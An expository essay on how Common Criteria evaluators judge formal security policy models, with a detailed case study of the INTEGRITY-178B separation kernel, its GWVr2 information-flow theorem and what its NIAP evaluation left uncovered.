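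In the last work unit, the evaluator checks whether the tool's documentation defines the meaning of every statement in the model and the proofs. A good tool should also help prevent misuse, for instance by rejecting invalid constructions or issuing warnings. According to Common Criteria, the "critical test" is whether the evaluator can understand the source code of the models and proofs, which depends as much on the evaluator's ability as on the documentation. An evaluator who cannot read the model can still rerun it and get identical results, but cannot judge whether it contains the right policy.

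The laboratory cannot do any of these checks without the tools. CEM:2022 lists the tools among the developer's evidence, but the standard itself did not require developers to supply them. In June 2024, CCMB issued a mandatory correction requiring the developer to provide all the tools used for the model, the properties, the proofs and the demonstrations.

### Planting errors

CEM:2022 mentions one experiment, inserting errors into the model by hand to show that the formalism can detect flaws. It adds that this capability is "necessary but not sufficient".

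The power supply model can illustrate this with two errors, neither of which comes from CEM:2022 or from Thumser. Suppose that the evaluator changes the model so that switch S1 flips only engine 1, instead of engines 1 and 2. Pressing S1, S2, S4 and S6 now turns off all seven engines. The claim that the supply never reaches the all-off state is then false, and the proof fails at the step about pairs of engines, so a proof tool that still accepts the proof can't be relied on.

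If the tool rejects the proof, the evaluator learns that the tool can catch this error. It might miss others, so the test is not sufficient even for checking the tool.

A proof that the tool accepts is an even weaker test of the policy. Suppose the evaluator leaves the switches alone and changes the starting state so that only engine 7 is running. One is odd, as seven is, so every later step of the proof is still valid and the tool accepts the result. The building needs three engines, so it starts with too little power, yet the supply counts as "secure".

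If an evaluator makes the product plainly worse and the proof still succeeds, the tool has worked correctly, but the property does not protect against the weakness the evaluator introduced. In the smart card example, the evaluator could remove the check on who may load new code. If the developer proved only that programs cannot read one another's memory, the proof might well still succeed, and the evaluator would know to ask about code loading.

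CEM:2022 discusses planted errors only as evidence about tools, and says that one "can" use them, so a laboratory may skip the experiment. Using them to probe the properties would take little effort once the proofs run automatically. But the evaluator has to think of the right error to plant, just as Good's suggestion of trying to prove theorems that ought to follow from the definitions requires thinking of the right theorem. Someone who believes that one engine is enough will see nothing wrong with the second result.

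### How Europe decides what is enough

The rule that the model must cover everything caused problems before it was widely used. The *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ* (2024) from TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, told smart card developers that the formal model was "no longer practical" under CC:2022. The problem was urgent because new certifications in the Netherlands had to use CC:2022 from 1 July 2024.

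The European certification bodies responded with their temporary exception for chips and Java Cards. When TrustCB described the exception in 2024, it was unclear whether it would also apply under EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, and TrustCB advised developers not to rely on it for long projects. ENISA settled the question in December 2025, after the European Cybersecurity Certification Group had given its opinion in November, by publishing a version of the exception as an EUCC state-of-the-art document. These documents specify evaluation methods, techniques and tools to clarify what the scheme requires.

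The evaluator still performs the same fourteen work units. Under the 2024 Joint Interpretation Library document, they apply to the modelled parts as if those parts were the whole security functionality. An omission within the modelled parts still leads to a fail verdict, but functions outside them need no formal model.

The European exception changes who judges the scope. Under Note 12, a laboratory wrote an ideal list for one product and the certification body arbitrated. A working group of certification bodies now decides once for a whole type of product under the exception. The group must judge the minimum scope to be "meaningful" for that type, but the document does not define "meaningful".

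This has the advantage of holding every developer of a given type of product to the same minimum, with no exceptions for special circumstances. TrustCB points out that if a chip has the relevant functions, the developer must claim them in the security target as well as model them, which makes "creative minimal" claims difficult. This requirement partly closes the loophole in CEM:2022 that lets a developer narrow the security target to fit the model.

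The minimum is not very ambitious, though. TrustCB considers the scope for Java Cards to be the current standard approach. It is also the same for every product of the type. If a chip has an unusual function that an attacker would target first, the developer may add it to the model, but nobody has to ask why it is missing, whereas the French evaluator had to.

### What a machine can settle

Most of the checks in CEM:2022 have a part that a computer can settle and a part that it can't.

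| Check | What a computer can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether every requirement and objective has an entry | Whether the entry is about the same thing |
| Accuracy | Whether the formulas are well formed | Whether they mean what the sentences in the security target mean |
| Abstraction | Which planted errors the properties fail to detect | Whether the omitted details matter |
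| Proof | Whether each step follows from the one before | Whether the unproven assertions are true of the product |
| Link to the functional specification | The proof, where both sides are formal | The argument, where one side is not |
| Tools | Whether the same version gives the same results | Whether the tool is sound and suits the task |

CEM:2022 gives clear instructions for the left-hand part of the work. It tells the evaluator to expect identical results, fail the model for a single omission and look up known faults in the tools. For the right-hand part, it mostly tells the evaluator to "determine" that something is accurate or appropriate. The group-of-users example is the only one in the fourteen work units that shows what an inaccurate model looks like.

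CEM:2022 has no work unit for the French evaluator's independent list of what a model of the product should prove. The list is no longer needed to check scope when the model must cover the entire security target. A developer who left code loading out of the model under version 3.1 might have negotiated the omission with the French authorities, but would fail under the full CC:2022 rule.

The list also made the evaluator form a view of the product's security before accepting the developer's. The completeness rule does not require this. Under CEM:2022, the evaluator reads the developer's objective, then the formula, then the explanation of why they match. Because the developer wrote all three, it is easy to agree with the explanation. The French evaluator at least had to consult the state of the art, which came from outside the developer's documents.

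Under CEM:2022, a laboratory may still write such a list, and a certification body may still require one. France did so in 2008, when the wording of the work unit did not call for it either.

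## What does the separation policy proved for INTEGRITY-178B say?

INTEGRITY-178B is a real-time operating system that Green Hills Software developed for aircraft, where programs of very different importance share one computer. Its separation kernel keeps these programs in separate partitions. Green Hills produced the formal security policy model with Rockwell Collins, an avionics company whose engineers later published the theorem and much of the proof method.

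### Separation kernels

In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) suggested designing a secure system as if it were a network of separate machines. One machine might hold secret files, another encrypt messages and a third connect to the outside world. Security would come partly from the machines' physical separation and partly from trusted functions in a few of them. The kernel's purpose is to let the whole network run on a single processor.

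Rushby wanted the kernel only to keep the partitions as isolated as separate machines would be, apart from the connections that the designer has planned, and not to enforce a security policy. Bell and LaPadula's model requires a security level for every user and file, while a separation kernel requires only a definition of which partitions may communicate with which others.

Isolation also matters for safety. Richards (2010) explains in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel* that a fault in one application must never be noticeable in another or make another miss a deadline. The kernel therefore strictly divides memory and processor time among applications. This division can also stop one program from signalling to another without authorisation, so a kernel built for aircraft was a reasonable candidate for a security evaluation.

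### The 2003 policy

Rockwell Collins already had a formal policy for separation kernels. Greve, Wilding and Vanfleet had published it in *A Separation Kernel Formal Security Policy* (2003) to describe exactly what such a kernel provides. It is called the GWV policy, after their initials. It is written in ACL2, which combines a logic derived from the programming language Common Lisp with a program for finding and checking proofs.

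The policy uses these ingredients, here in slightly simplified notation:

- A state s records everything in the machine at one moment, and next(s) is the state one step later.
- current(s) is the partition that is running in state s.
- Memory consists of named segments. segs(p) lists the segments of partition p, and s[a] is the value of segment a in state s.
- dia(a), short for "direct interaction allowed", lists the segments that may influence segment a.

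The policy is that the next value of a segment may depend only on the segment itself and on those segments of the running partition that may influence it. Logic has no ready-made symbol for "depends only on", so the policy compares two states. If they agree on everything that may matter, they must also agree on the result:

- Let D be the set of segments that are in both dia(a) and segs(current(s)).
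- Suppose that current(s) = current(t), that s[a] = t[a], and that s[b] = t[b] for every segment b in D.
- Then next(s)[a] = next(t)[a].

This must hold for every segment a and every pair of states s and t. Since dia and segs take only names as inputs, neither the permitted flows nor the ownership of memory can change while the machine runs. The policy doesn't cover how the machine starts, so Greve and colleagues note that someone has to show separately that the startup mechanism configures the machine to enforce dia.

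A small case, which is not in their paper, shows the policy at work. Partition P has two segments, "key" and "outbox". Partition Q has one, "inbox". Only inbox and outbox may influence inbox, and nothing in Q may influence key. P is running, and the two states differ only in the key:

| Segment | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| key | 5 | 8 |
| outbox | 2 | 2 |
| inbox | 10 | 10 |

For inbox, D contains only outbox, because outbox is the only segment of P that may influence inbox. The two states agree on outbox and inbox, so the policy requires them to agree on inbox after the next step. A kernel that adds outbox to inbox gives 12 from both states and passes. A faulty kernel that adds the key gives 15 from one state and 18 from the other, so it violates the policy.

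If Q is running, D contains only inbox. Outbox then cannot influence inbox, even though dia permits it, because outbox belongs to a partition that is not running. A message from P therefore has to arrive while P is running.

### The argument for the policy

Greve and colleagues argued for their policy by using it to prove that a simple firewall works and to derive three theorems. Others had proposed these theorems as good properties for a separation kernel, in publications, informal discussions or both. ACL2 checked that each theorem is a special case of the policy.

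By the exfiltration theorem, if no segment of the running partition may influence segment a, then a's next value depends only on its present value. In the small case, this protects the key while Q is running. The theorem follows directly from the policy, because D is empty under this condition.

Mediation means that a segment's next value depends only on its present value and on the segments of the running partition. D is always part of the running partition's memory, so two states that agree on all of that memory also agree on D. Mediation therefore follows from the policy.

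**Infiltration** requires that if segment a belongs to the running partition, its next value depends only on that partition's segments. This is the special case of mediation in which a is already among the segments on which the states agree.

The exfiltration theorem closely resembles an axiom of an earlier project, the Mathematically Analyzed Separation Kernel, but Greve and colleagues point out two differences. Their policy allows a segment to change for reasons unrelated to the running partition, such as a free-running counter or data arriving from outside. It also controls flows between segments rather than between whole partitions, so a designer can treat an inbox differently from read-only program memory.

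The three theorems show that the GWV policy is at least as strong as what others had asked for. It is in fact stronger, because the faulty kernel that adds P's key to Q's inbox violates the full policy but satisfies all three theorems, provided it changes nothing else. Exfiltration does not apply, since P has one segment that may influence the inbox. Mediation allows the leak, since the key belongs to the running partition. Infiltration concerns only P's own segments, which do not change. The theorems miss the fault because mediation and infiltration do not use dia, and exfiltration uses it only when D is empty.

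As with Good's test, a property that nobody thought to propose would not be on the list.

### A schedule that programs can influence

Rockwell Collins had proved the GWV policy for its AAMP7G microprocessor, which has a separation kernel in hardware. That kernel's schedule is fixed in advance, and application software cannot affect the scheduler. According to Richards, the original theorem applies only to strict, static schedulers of this kind.

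INTEGRITY-178B is more dynamic. Each partition has fixed time windows, but it can contain many threads (separate sequences of instructions), and the kernel chooses which thread of the current partition runs next. Earlier steps can influence that choice. The kernel also keeps much of its information in data structures that change as it runs, so a fixed list of named segments describes that information poorly. Richards concludes that none of the existing formal definitions of separation could express anything meaningful about the kernel.

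The replacement, GWVr2, is more general. It has no partitions, no running partition and no fixed list of permitted influences. It describes the kernel as a function called "system", which takes the current state and returns the next one. For convenience, the state includes the machine's inputs and outputs.

The theorem compares this function with a modified version of itself, in five steps:

1. Break the state into its smallest elements, and call their number S.
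2. Make S copies of the system, and use each copy to compute the next value of only one element.
3. For each copy, write down which elements of the present state it may use. Together, these lists form a dependency graph.
4. Give each copy only the elements on its list.
5. Collect the S results into a new state. The whole construction is called system*.

GWVr2 is then a single equation, which must hold for every state of interest:

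system(state) = system*(graph, state)

If the two sides always agree, each copy's list included everything that copy needed. The graph therefore contains every flow of information in one step of the system. Richards states that this theorem is the Common Criteria security policy model for INTEGRITY-178B.

A copy still needs some value for each element it does not receive. In a chapter of Hardin (2010), *Design and Verification of Microprocessor Systems for High-Assurance Applications*, David Greve fills these gaps with values that change the result, if any such values exist. If the result stays the same, no other values could change it, so the missing elements do not matter.

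### Three variables and two graphs

Suppose, in another invented example, that a system has three variables: x, which anyone can read; y, a counter; and z, a secret key. One step adds y to x, adds 1 to y and leaves z unchanged. If the system starts with x = 1, y = 2 and z = 9, the next state is x = 3, y = 3 and z = 9.

The smallest graph that works lists x and y for the new x, y for the new y, and z for the new z. The copy that computes x receives 1 and 2 and returns 3, whatever value replaces the key. The other two copies also return the correct values, so the equation holds. If someone deletes y from the list for x, the copy that computes x may receive 7 in place of 2. It then returns 8 instead of 3, and the equation fails.

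If the graph lists all three variables for every output, each copy receives the complete state and is the same as the original system, so the equation holds again. With every variable listed, it would hold for any system.

If the system now adds the key to x instead of the counter, anyone who can see x before and after the step can work out the key. The first graph no longer satisfies the theorem, because its list for x lacks z. But the developer can add z to that list without changing the system, and the theorem then holds even though the system leaks its key. The graph that lists everything satisfies the theorem without any changes.

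| New value | Smallest graph, safe system | Smallest graph, leaking system | Trivial graph, either system |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x, y | x, z | x, y, z |
| y | y | y | x, y, z |
| z | z | z | x, y, z |

For the safe system, 32 graphs satisfy the theorem, from the smallest to the trivial one, and half of them list the key as an influence on x.

Proving GWVr2 therefore shows that a graph is complete, but not that the flows in it are permitted. Richards and Greve both acknowledge this. Richards mentions the trivial graph and says that anyone can add entries to the smallest graph without affecting the theorem. Greve's chapter in Hardin includes a machine-checked proof, for the closely related theorem GWVr1, that the graph in which everything depends on everything fits any function. Greve adds that such a graph is not a particularly useful description.

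The 2003 policy is less exposed to this problem. If dia allows every segment to influence every other, D becomes the whole memory of the running partition, and the policy becomes the mediation theorem. It still prevents a partition that is not running from influencing any other partition's memory, whereas GWVr2 with the trivial graph excludes nothing.

Greve also warns that the choice of elements can make an information flow theorem empty. If the modeller treats x, y and z as one large element, that element can depend only on itself, which hides the leak from z to x. If the chosen elements do not cover the whole state, the uncovered part could serve as a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant for communication. A reviewer would therefore need to examine the list of elements as well as the graph.

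### Keeping the graph useful

A proof fails if the graph omits an influence. For example, one of the small programs in Greve's chapter in Hardin copies location 7 into location 4 if location 0 contains 3, and otherwise does nothing. The proof fails if the graph lists only location 7 as an influence on location 4. The graph must also list location 0, whether or not the test succeeds, because the outcome depends on the test.

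This strictness caused trouble with INTEGRITY-178B. GWVr1 compares two states, as the 2003 policy does, and requires the results to agree whenever the listed inputs agree. Greve illustrates the difficulty with a program that reads a number from location 0 and, unless the number is negative, writes a 1 to the location with that number. Suppose location 5 contains 8. It keeps its 8 if location 0 contains -1, but changes to 1 if location 0 contains 5. GWVr1 therefore requires location 0 to be on the list of inputs for location 5 and, by the same reasoning, on the list for every other location.

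Before a C program follows a pointer (a stored memory address), it usually checks that the pointer is not null (empty). The kernel contains many such checks. If every part of the state has to depend on every check, the graph soon becomes almost as uninformative as the trivial graph.

GWVr2 avoids this by treating unchanged locations separately. When location 0 contains -1, the graph does not list location 5 as changeable, and the theorem requires only that location 5 stay the same. When location 0 contains 5, the graph lists location 5 as changeable and location 0 as an influence on it.

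The graph is now smaller, but it varies with the state. A reviewer who looked only at the graph for -1 would find no flow from location 0 to location 5. Yet someone who sees that location 5 did not change learns that location 0 did not contain 5. To find every flow, the reviewer has to consider the graphs for all the states the system can reach.

### A model that resembles the C code

The theorem is about a mathematical model of the kernel, so it applies to the real program only to the extent that the model matches it. The Common Criteria require the developer to submit a detailed design and the source code as separate documents. Someone has to compare the two, which is typically slow manual work.

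Richards writes that the team made this comparison easier by matching each action in the C code to one action in the ACL2 model, and vice versa. A reviewer can read the two side by side.

The model represents the kernel's memory as a tree, like folders and files. A path of names leads to each value, and a C pointer is a path stored as a value. In Richards' illustration, State.Struct2.Value4 contains the path State.Struct1.Value2, and the value at that path is 123, so following the pointer gives 123.

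ACL2 functions cannot overwrite anything in memory. They take a state and return a new one. The team wrote a set of macros, which are automatic translation rules, so that the model could still look like a list of instructions. Three lines from one function show the resemblance:

| C code | ACL2 model |
|---|---|
| `NextInList = Element -> next;` | `(NextInList = (* Element -> next))` |
| `TheList->First = NULL;` | `((TheList -> First) @= (NULL))` |
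| `PrevInList->next = NextInList;` | `((PrevInList -> next) @= NextInList)` |

The symbol `@=` marks an assignment that changes the stored state, while a plain equals sign sets a temporary variable.

The model differs from the kernel's code in two places. ACL2 has no loops, so the model uses functions that call themselves. ACL2 also requires a proof that every function eventually stops, and it cannot handle a function that calls itself on the result of another call to itself. Where the kernel does this, a counter limits the number of calls, so the team could write them out one after another in the model.

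An operating system kernel is meant never to stop, so the modellers defined one step as one pass through the loop that schedules threads. Each pass starts and ends at the point where the kernel has stopped the previous thread and saved its state, and where the system state determines what runs next. Richards calls the states at these points "secure", meaning that the model's assumptions hold, for example that the data structures are well formed. The term doesn't mean that every earlier flow was permitted.

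Interrupts, which are hardware signals that the kernel must handle, can arrive at any time. The model handles them at the end of each step using two "oracles", functions that it leaves unspecified. One gives the number of interrupts that have arrived, and the other gives the type of each. Because the proof cannot rely on particular values from these functions, it must hold for any number of interrupts in any order.

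The model represents applications only by their system calls, the requests they make to the kernel, because nobody can know in advance what customers will run in the partitions. One oracle supplies the number of calls and another supplies the type of each, so the proof covers system calls from hostile programs as well as well-behaved ones. Hardware-dependent code appears in the model only as an outline with assumed properties.

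### Removing an element from a list

Richards illustrates the method with a short function called RemoveFromList. The kernel keeps some of its data in circular lists, in which each element has pointers to the next and previous elements. A separate pointer, called First, marks where the list begins.

For example, suppose a list has three elements, A, B and C, and First points to A. To remove B, the function looks up B's neighbours, sets A's next pointer to C and C's previous pointer to A, and clears both of B's pointers. If B were first, the function would also set First to C, and if B were alone, it would empty First. The ACL2 version goes through the same cases in the same order.

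Each function in the model has a companion that computes its dependency graph. For RemoveFromList, the companion collects every element of the list, then lists all their pointers and First as locations that may change. It gives all these locations the same set of influences. For the list A, B, C, the locations are the six pointers between elements and First. Each may depend on all seven locations and on the function's two inputs, the list and the element to remove.

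This is far more than the function needs. Removing B changes only four of the seven locations and leaves the others, such as C's next pointer, unchanged. Within the list, the published graph is in effect the trivial graph. Such a broad graph is easier to write and to prove, and it is harmless if the whole list belongs to one partition. If a list contained elements from two partitions, the graph would show flows between them in both directions, and a reviewer would have to determine which were real.

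### The two lemmas

Richards proves GWVr2 for a function using two lemmas. Both rely on a stated assumption about when the function works properly. For RemoveFromList, the assumption is that the element is in the list.

The first is the **Workhorse lemma**. For any location that the graph lists as changeable, if two states satisfy the assumption and agree on everything in that location's list of influences, then they agree on the location after the function has run. This shows that no influence is missing from the list.

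If the graph listed only the function's two inputs as influences, the lemma would fail. Two states could have the same inputs but different lists, with A, B, C in one and A, B, D in the other. After B is removed, A's next pointer would lead to C in the first state and to D in the second.

The second is the **ClearP lemma**, which shows that the function changes nothing outside the locations the graph lists as changeable. It states that if those locations are erased from the states before and after the function runs, what remains of the two states is identical. If the developer forgot to list C's previous pointer, the lemma would fail, because the function changes that pointer from B to A.

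The two lemmas match the two halves of GWVr2 as Greve's chapter in Hardin divides it. One half covers locations that may change, and the other covers locations that may not. Greve proves that the halves together are equivalent to the original equation, and says that nobody has used the original form directly in practice because the divided form suits automated proof better. An evaluator following the proofs would therefore spend most of the time on the lemmas.

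Adding a location to the changeable list makes ClearP easier to satisfy, and adding an influence does the same for the Workhorse lemma, so listing too much in a graph does not make either lemma fail.

The proof builds up from single functions to the whole kernel. When one function calls another, the caller's graph must include all the dependencies of the called function. Graphs also combine over time. If B influences A in one step, and C influenced B in the step before, the combined graph shows that C influences A. A program therefore cannot hide a flow by sending it through an intermediate location.

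### The link to the permitted flows

Whoever builds a system with INTEGRITY-178B, called the System Architect in the security target (Green Hills Software, 2008), decides which flows the system permits. The architect writes a configuration file that defines the partitions, their memory and processor time, and the rules for sharing between them. The kernel must deny any flow between partitions that the file does not explicitly authorise, and no program can change the configuration while the system runs.

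Green Hills Software's later *Security Target* (2010) describes tools for checking that the file matches what the architect intended. The development tools convert the file into a machine-readable form, and a utility called gdump converts it back so that a person can inspect the result.

In the 2003 policy, these permissions would be in dia. GWVr2 keeps the name, which still stands for "direct interaction allowed", but changes its meaning. In the model that Richards describes, the function DIA looks up a location's influences in the dependency graph. That graph comes from the analysis of the code, so it lists the influences that the code may have, whether or not an architect has allowed them.

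The graph guarantees separation only with a further proof. Greve's chapter in Hardin shows how to prove noninterference between two groups of locations, called Red and Black, meaning that nothing Red does can affect what Black later contains. Some of the conditions concern Red alone, such as that its action writes only to Red locations. The main condition is that no Red location ever appears among the influences on a Black one, however many steps the whole system runs. Greve calls this condition "the true heart of the noninterference theorem". The trivial graph fails it because it lists every Red location as an influence on every Black one.

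Greve's proof assumes that the system's step satisfies GWVr1, the version of GWV that gave such large graphs for INTEGRITY-178B. Applying the proof to this kernel would require either a GWVr1 graph small enough to be useful or a version of the proof for GWVr2.

Greve reports a proof that an abstract model of the AAMP7G processor implemented the desired communication policy between partitions. For INTEGRITY-178B, Greve reports only that the team derived the system's information flow from that of its parts. Richards describes the graph and the proof that it is complete, but gives no theorem comparing the graph with the configuration file.

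In the security target, Green Hills Software says in general terms that the model formally describes all the policies that can be formally modelled, and that it comes with a rationale that it is consistent and complete with respect to the product's policies. That rationale would have to explain why each graph entry that crosses from one partition to another corresponds to a flow the architect has authorised.

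## How was INTEGRITY-178B evaluated, and what did its model leave out?

In April 2005, Green Hills Software (2005) announced that it had hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an American contractor with an accredited laboratory, to evaluate INTEGRITY. The company was aiming for EAL6+, which is EAL6 with some stricter requirements. No operating system had yet earned a certificate above EAL5.

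The kernel had a head start because Green Hills already had the documents and tests that aviation regulators demand. Richards cites a University of Idaho study which concluded that a product with this evidence could reach even EAL7 by meeting a few remaining requirements. The most significant was formal analysis.

### Who wrote the model

Rockwell Collins was already working on the formal analysis under a contract from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. According to Green Hills Software, the laboratory had initiated the certification to improve the security of future military programmes. The F-35 and F/A-22 fighter programmes and an unmanned combat aircraft project provided part of the money. The team developed the theorem for INTEGRITY-178B from the 2003 GWV policy, which was written by Greve and Wilding of Rockwell Collins and Vanfleet of the Department of Defense.

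INTEGRITY-178B is therefore not simply a case of a vendor writing its own policy. Green Hills had a commercial interest in a policy that was easy to prove, but the Air Force wanted to use the kernel in aircraft, so a weak policy would have put Air Force secrets at risk. A buyer would not learn this from the security target, where Green Hills describes the model as its own work "in collaboration with Rockwell-Collins".

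But a customer who pays for a model has not necessarily reviewed it. The Air Force also had reason to want the evaluation to succeed, since it had started the effort and its programmes were helping to pay for it. Rockwell Collins supplied the theorem, the model and the proofs, so a mistaken idea of separation could have affected all three.

### The government's requirements

The requirements came from the National Security Agency (NSA), whose Information Assurance Directorate published them as a protection profile, *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007). The version that SAIC used is dated 29 June 2007, more than two years after the evaluation began. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US certification body, followed in July with its *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* (2007),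 which had reviewers from MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues from the Naval Postgraduate School and MITRE, later explained the choices behind the profile and reported several errors in it.

The profile requires a type of policy called the Partitioned Information Flow Policy. A flow connects a subject, such as a running program, with a resource, such as a region of memory, and its direction is either read or write. The system's configuration sets each flow to "allow", "deny" or "null", and null means deny when the flow is between two partitions.

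A developer can enforce the policy in two forms:

- In the partition form, the rules apply to pairs of partitions. If partition P may write to partition Q, the policy lets every program in P write to every resource in Q.
- In the least-privilege form, the architect can also write rules for single programs and resources, and these override the rules for partitions. P might have general permission to write to Q, while one program in P has no access to Q's encryption keys.

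In the security target, Green Hills Software chose the coarser partition form. This was a policy choice, but the government had defined both options.

The profile also required a formal model, in almost the same words as version 2.3 of the standard, but did not supply one. Rockwell Collins still had to choose a theorem to express the idea that the kernel permits only authorised flows. It chose GWVr2, which shows that a list of flows is complete but not that anyone authorised them.

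### A method developed during the evaluation

SAIC finished its evaluation in April 2008, and NIAP issued the certificate on 1 September. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) is the main public account of what happened between those dates.

American laboratories used the Common Evaluation Methodology for EAL1 to EAL4, and NIAP decided case by case how to evaluate products at higher levels. Many of the profile's requirements had no work units. SAIC's evaluators combined three versions of the methodology and developed "substantial evaluation methodology", which the validators approved. The validators also reviewed individual work units and successive drafts of SAIC's report. At three points they formed a Technical Oversight Panel to examine the security target, the design and the tests in detail. NIAP mentions no separate panel for the formal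 model, though the panel on the design may have discussed it.

The security target reproduces the instructions to the evaluator for each requirement. For the model, the evaluator must only confirm that the developer's evidence meets all the requirements for content and presentation. For the functional specification, the evaluator must also determine that the specification captures the security requirements accurately and completely. The evaluator must also check a selection of the proofs that link one document to the next.

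No instruction therefore directly required SAIC to judge whether GWVr2 was the right theorem. SAIC could still have raised the question when it examined the developer's rationale for the model, and refused to pass the rationale if it was unconvincing.

The public cannot find out whether this happened, because SAIC recorded the reasons for its verdicts in a proprietary part of its report. The published result is that every work unit passed, as it must in any evaluation that ends in a certificate. When a work unit failed or was inconclusive, SAIC told Green Hills what to fix and repeated the check where necessary. A reader can't tell how many attempts the model took to pass, or what changed along the way.

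SAIC's independence is also open to question. The security target's title page states that SAIC's testing laboratory prepared the document for Green Hills. The same laboratory then evaluated it and passed it. In one place the text refers to its author as "the evaluator". The authors are anonymous, so it is unclear whether SAIC had different people write and evaluate the document. The damage was probably limited, because SAIC copied most of the threats, objectives and requirements from the government's profile, and the oversight panel reviewed the result.

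The NSA was involved at almost every stage. It wrote the profile, ran NIAP jointly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and tested the finished kernel. This made the evaluation more independent of the vendor than most, but if the NSA's own idea of separation was flawed, few people in the process could have noticed.

### Did the kernel reach EAL6?

NIAP reports that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level" but meets the profile's requirements for "High Robustness". Yet the certificate for a later version, NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), lists the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness". According to Green Hills Software (2009), the 2008 certificate has the same label.

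The discrepancy arises because an assurance level is a fixed package of requirements, and a product must meet all of them. The profile combines 17 components from the standard with 19 that the government wrote or modified. A profile that replaces a component no longer matches the package, even if the replacement is stricter.

Neither the Information Assurance Directorate nor SAIC seems to have wanted to defend the EAL6+ label. The Directorate explains in the profile's introduction that the profile "makes no EAL claim". SAIC wrote in the security target that the profile does claim equivalence to EAL6+, but declined to repeat the claim and left it to the profile to justify. The label spread anyway, and the certificate catalogue sec-certs lists the kernel as EAL6+ in its entry *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*.

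In 2009 Marc Brown of Wind River, a competitor, publicly disputed the label, telling a trade magazine that Green Hills had certified its kernel under High Robustness but not EAL6+. Green Hills Software called this false, pointed to the certificate and demanded an apology. It added that High Robustness was significantly harder than EAL7, because the government had added 133 requirements to EAL7's 154.

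Brown was right about the technical conformance, and Green Hills correctly described what was on the certificate. High Robustness may well be harder, but that count comes from the vendor and doesn't measure how demanding the requirements are. The dispute makes little difference to the formal model, because the profile took the requirement for one from the standard and changed it only to make explicit which links to the functional specification need a formal proof.

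### What the proof did not cover

Rockwell Collins applied formal analysis only to the hardware-independent part of the kernel, so other kinds of evidence had to cover the rest.

| Outside the proof | What covered it |
|---|---|
| Hardware-dependent code | Manual review against a list of code characteristics |
| Secure start-up | Informal design documents and tests |
| The choice of permitted flows | A trained and trusted architect, with tools for checking the configuration |
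| Covert channels | The developer's analysis, checked by the NSA, and settings that reduce the channels |
| Guarantees of processor time | Design documents and tests |
| Attacks that nobody had modelled | Penetration testing by the NSA |

INTEGRITY-178B runs on many processors and circuit boards, and a thin layer of hardware-dependent code adapts it to each. Richards explains that the proof depends on properties the model assumes this layer has, so someone had to check that the real code has them.

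The team reviewed the layer's code by hand. NIAP supplied a list of characteristics that tend to make code correct, stable and easy to understand, such as the absence of pointer arithmetic (calculating memory addresses in the program). For every function in the layer, the team documented a justification for each characteristic. The team also had to confirm the properties assumed in the model.

That second task matters more for security, because a function can avoid pointer arithmetic and still give a program access to the wrong partition's memory. The memory management unit, a circuit in the processor, physically keeps partitions out of each other's memory, and the code that controls it presumably belongs to this layer. If so, the proof of separation depends on a manual review of that code.

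The proof covers what happens from one step to the next and assumes that the kernel starts in a secure state. Richards mentions evidence for this assumption but does not describe it.

The profile separately requires the start-up code to check that nobody has altered the kernel or its configuration data, and then either complete its work or halt the machine. The developer had to describe this code's design only informally. The laboratory had to judge whether the design was sufficient, rerun all the developer's start-up tests and add some of its own.

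**Configuration.** The kernel enforces whatever flow policy the architect configures. If the architect mistakenly lets a partition with secret maps write to one with a radio link, the kernel will pass the maps on without violating the theorem.

The Information Assurance Directorate warns that conformance to the profile does not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system protects national security information. Someone must also judge whether the configuration suits the application before the system is deployed, and the profile does not cover that judgement.

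The security target assumes that the architect is trained and trustworthy. The architect must put the permitted flows in order, for example from less secret to more secret. Any program that can send information the other way must also be trustworthy. To make mistakes less likely, SAIC concentrated its testing on the configuration and deployment tools. It added few tests of the kernel itself because the developer's automated tests already covered every instruction and branch of the code.

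One covert channel arises from what the security target calls jitter. If a program makes a kernel request just before its time window ends, the kernel has to finish the request, so the next partition starts late. A program in partition P could signal a 1 by making a slow request and a 0 by making none, and a program in partition Q could read the message by checking a clock. The model does not include how long a step takes, so the theorem would not reveal this delay.

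The requirement on covert channels has a blank for their maximum capacity. Instead of a number, Green Hills Software wrote that the maximum depends on how the architect configures scheduling and caching and controls jitter and exceptions. As with the blank in version 3.1, the developer could satisfy the requirement without committing to much.

NIAP reports that the kernel can eliminate most covert channels and reduce the others to any desired capacity, with some loss of performance. But the administrator's guide does not explain how the settings affect the remaining capacity. Most of that information is in the developer's covert channel analysis, which customers do not normally receive. Green Hills agreed to provide more detailed support under contract.

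The security target also assumes that the programs' trustworthiness, given the data they can reach, outweighs the risk that they will exploit these channels. This is a strong assumption for a kernel meant to contain programs that may be hostile.

The kernel guarantees each partition a share of processor time, partly so that one partition cannot block another. GWVr2 describes what may influence what, so it cannot express a guarantee that a program will run on time. Green Hills says the model also includes semiformal descriptions of the policies the team could not model formally, but does not list those policies.

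The profile reserves two tasks for NSA evaluators: checking the covert channel analysis, partly through tests, and carrying out their own vulnerability analysis and penetration tests. They completed the tests in August 2008, using the same kinds of tools as SAIC and some that the NSA had built. They concluded that the kernel could resist an attacker with high attack potential.

These tests are important because the NSA's team attacked the complete product, including everything the proof leaves out. The team could have found mistakes in the policy as well as in the code, since an attacker can exploit either. But NIAP does not report how long the team spent, what it tried or whether Green Hills had to fix anything, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the test was.

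### The second certificate

By November 2009, Green Hills Software counted six EAL6+ certifications, including a second in July 2009 for a customer with a different PowerPC processor. In sec-certs, the July entry is a maintenance update to the first certificate, for a processor board in the Joint Strike Fighter (F-35). The F-35 programme had helped pay for the model.

Maintenance is for changes that do not need a full new evaluation. Richards notes that the formal analysis can serve as evidence on several hardware platforms because it leaves out the hardware. The proof therefore does not cover the code that changes with each new processor.

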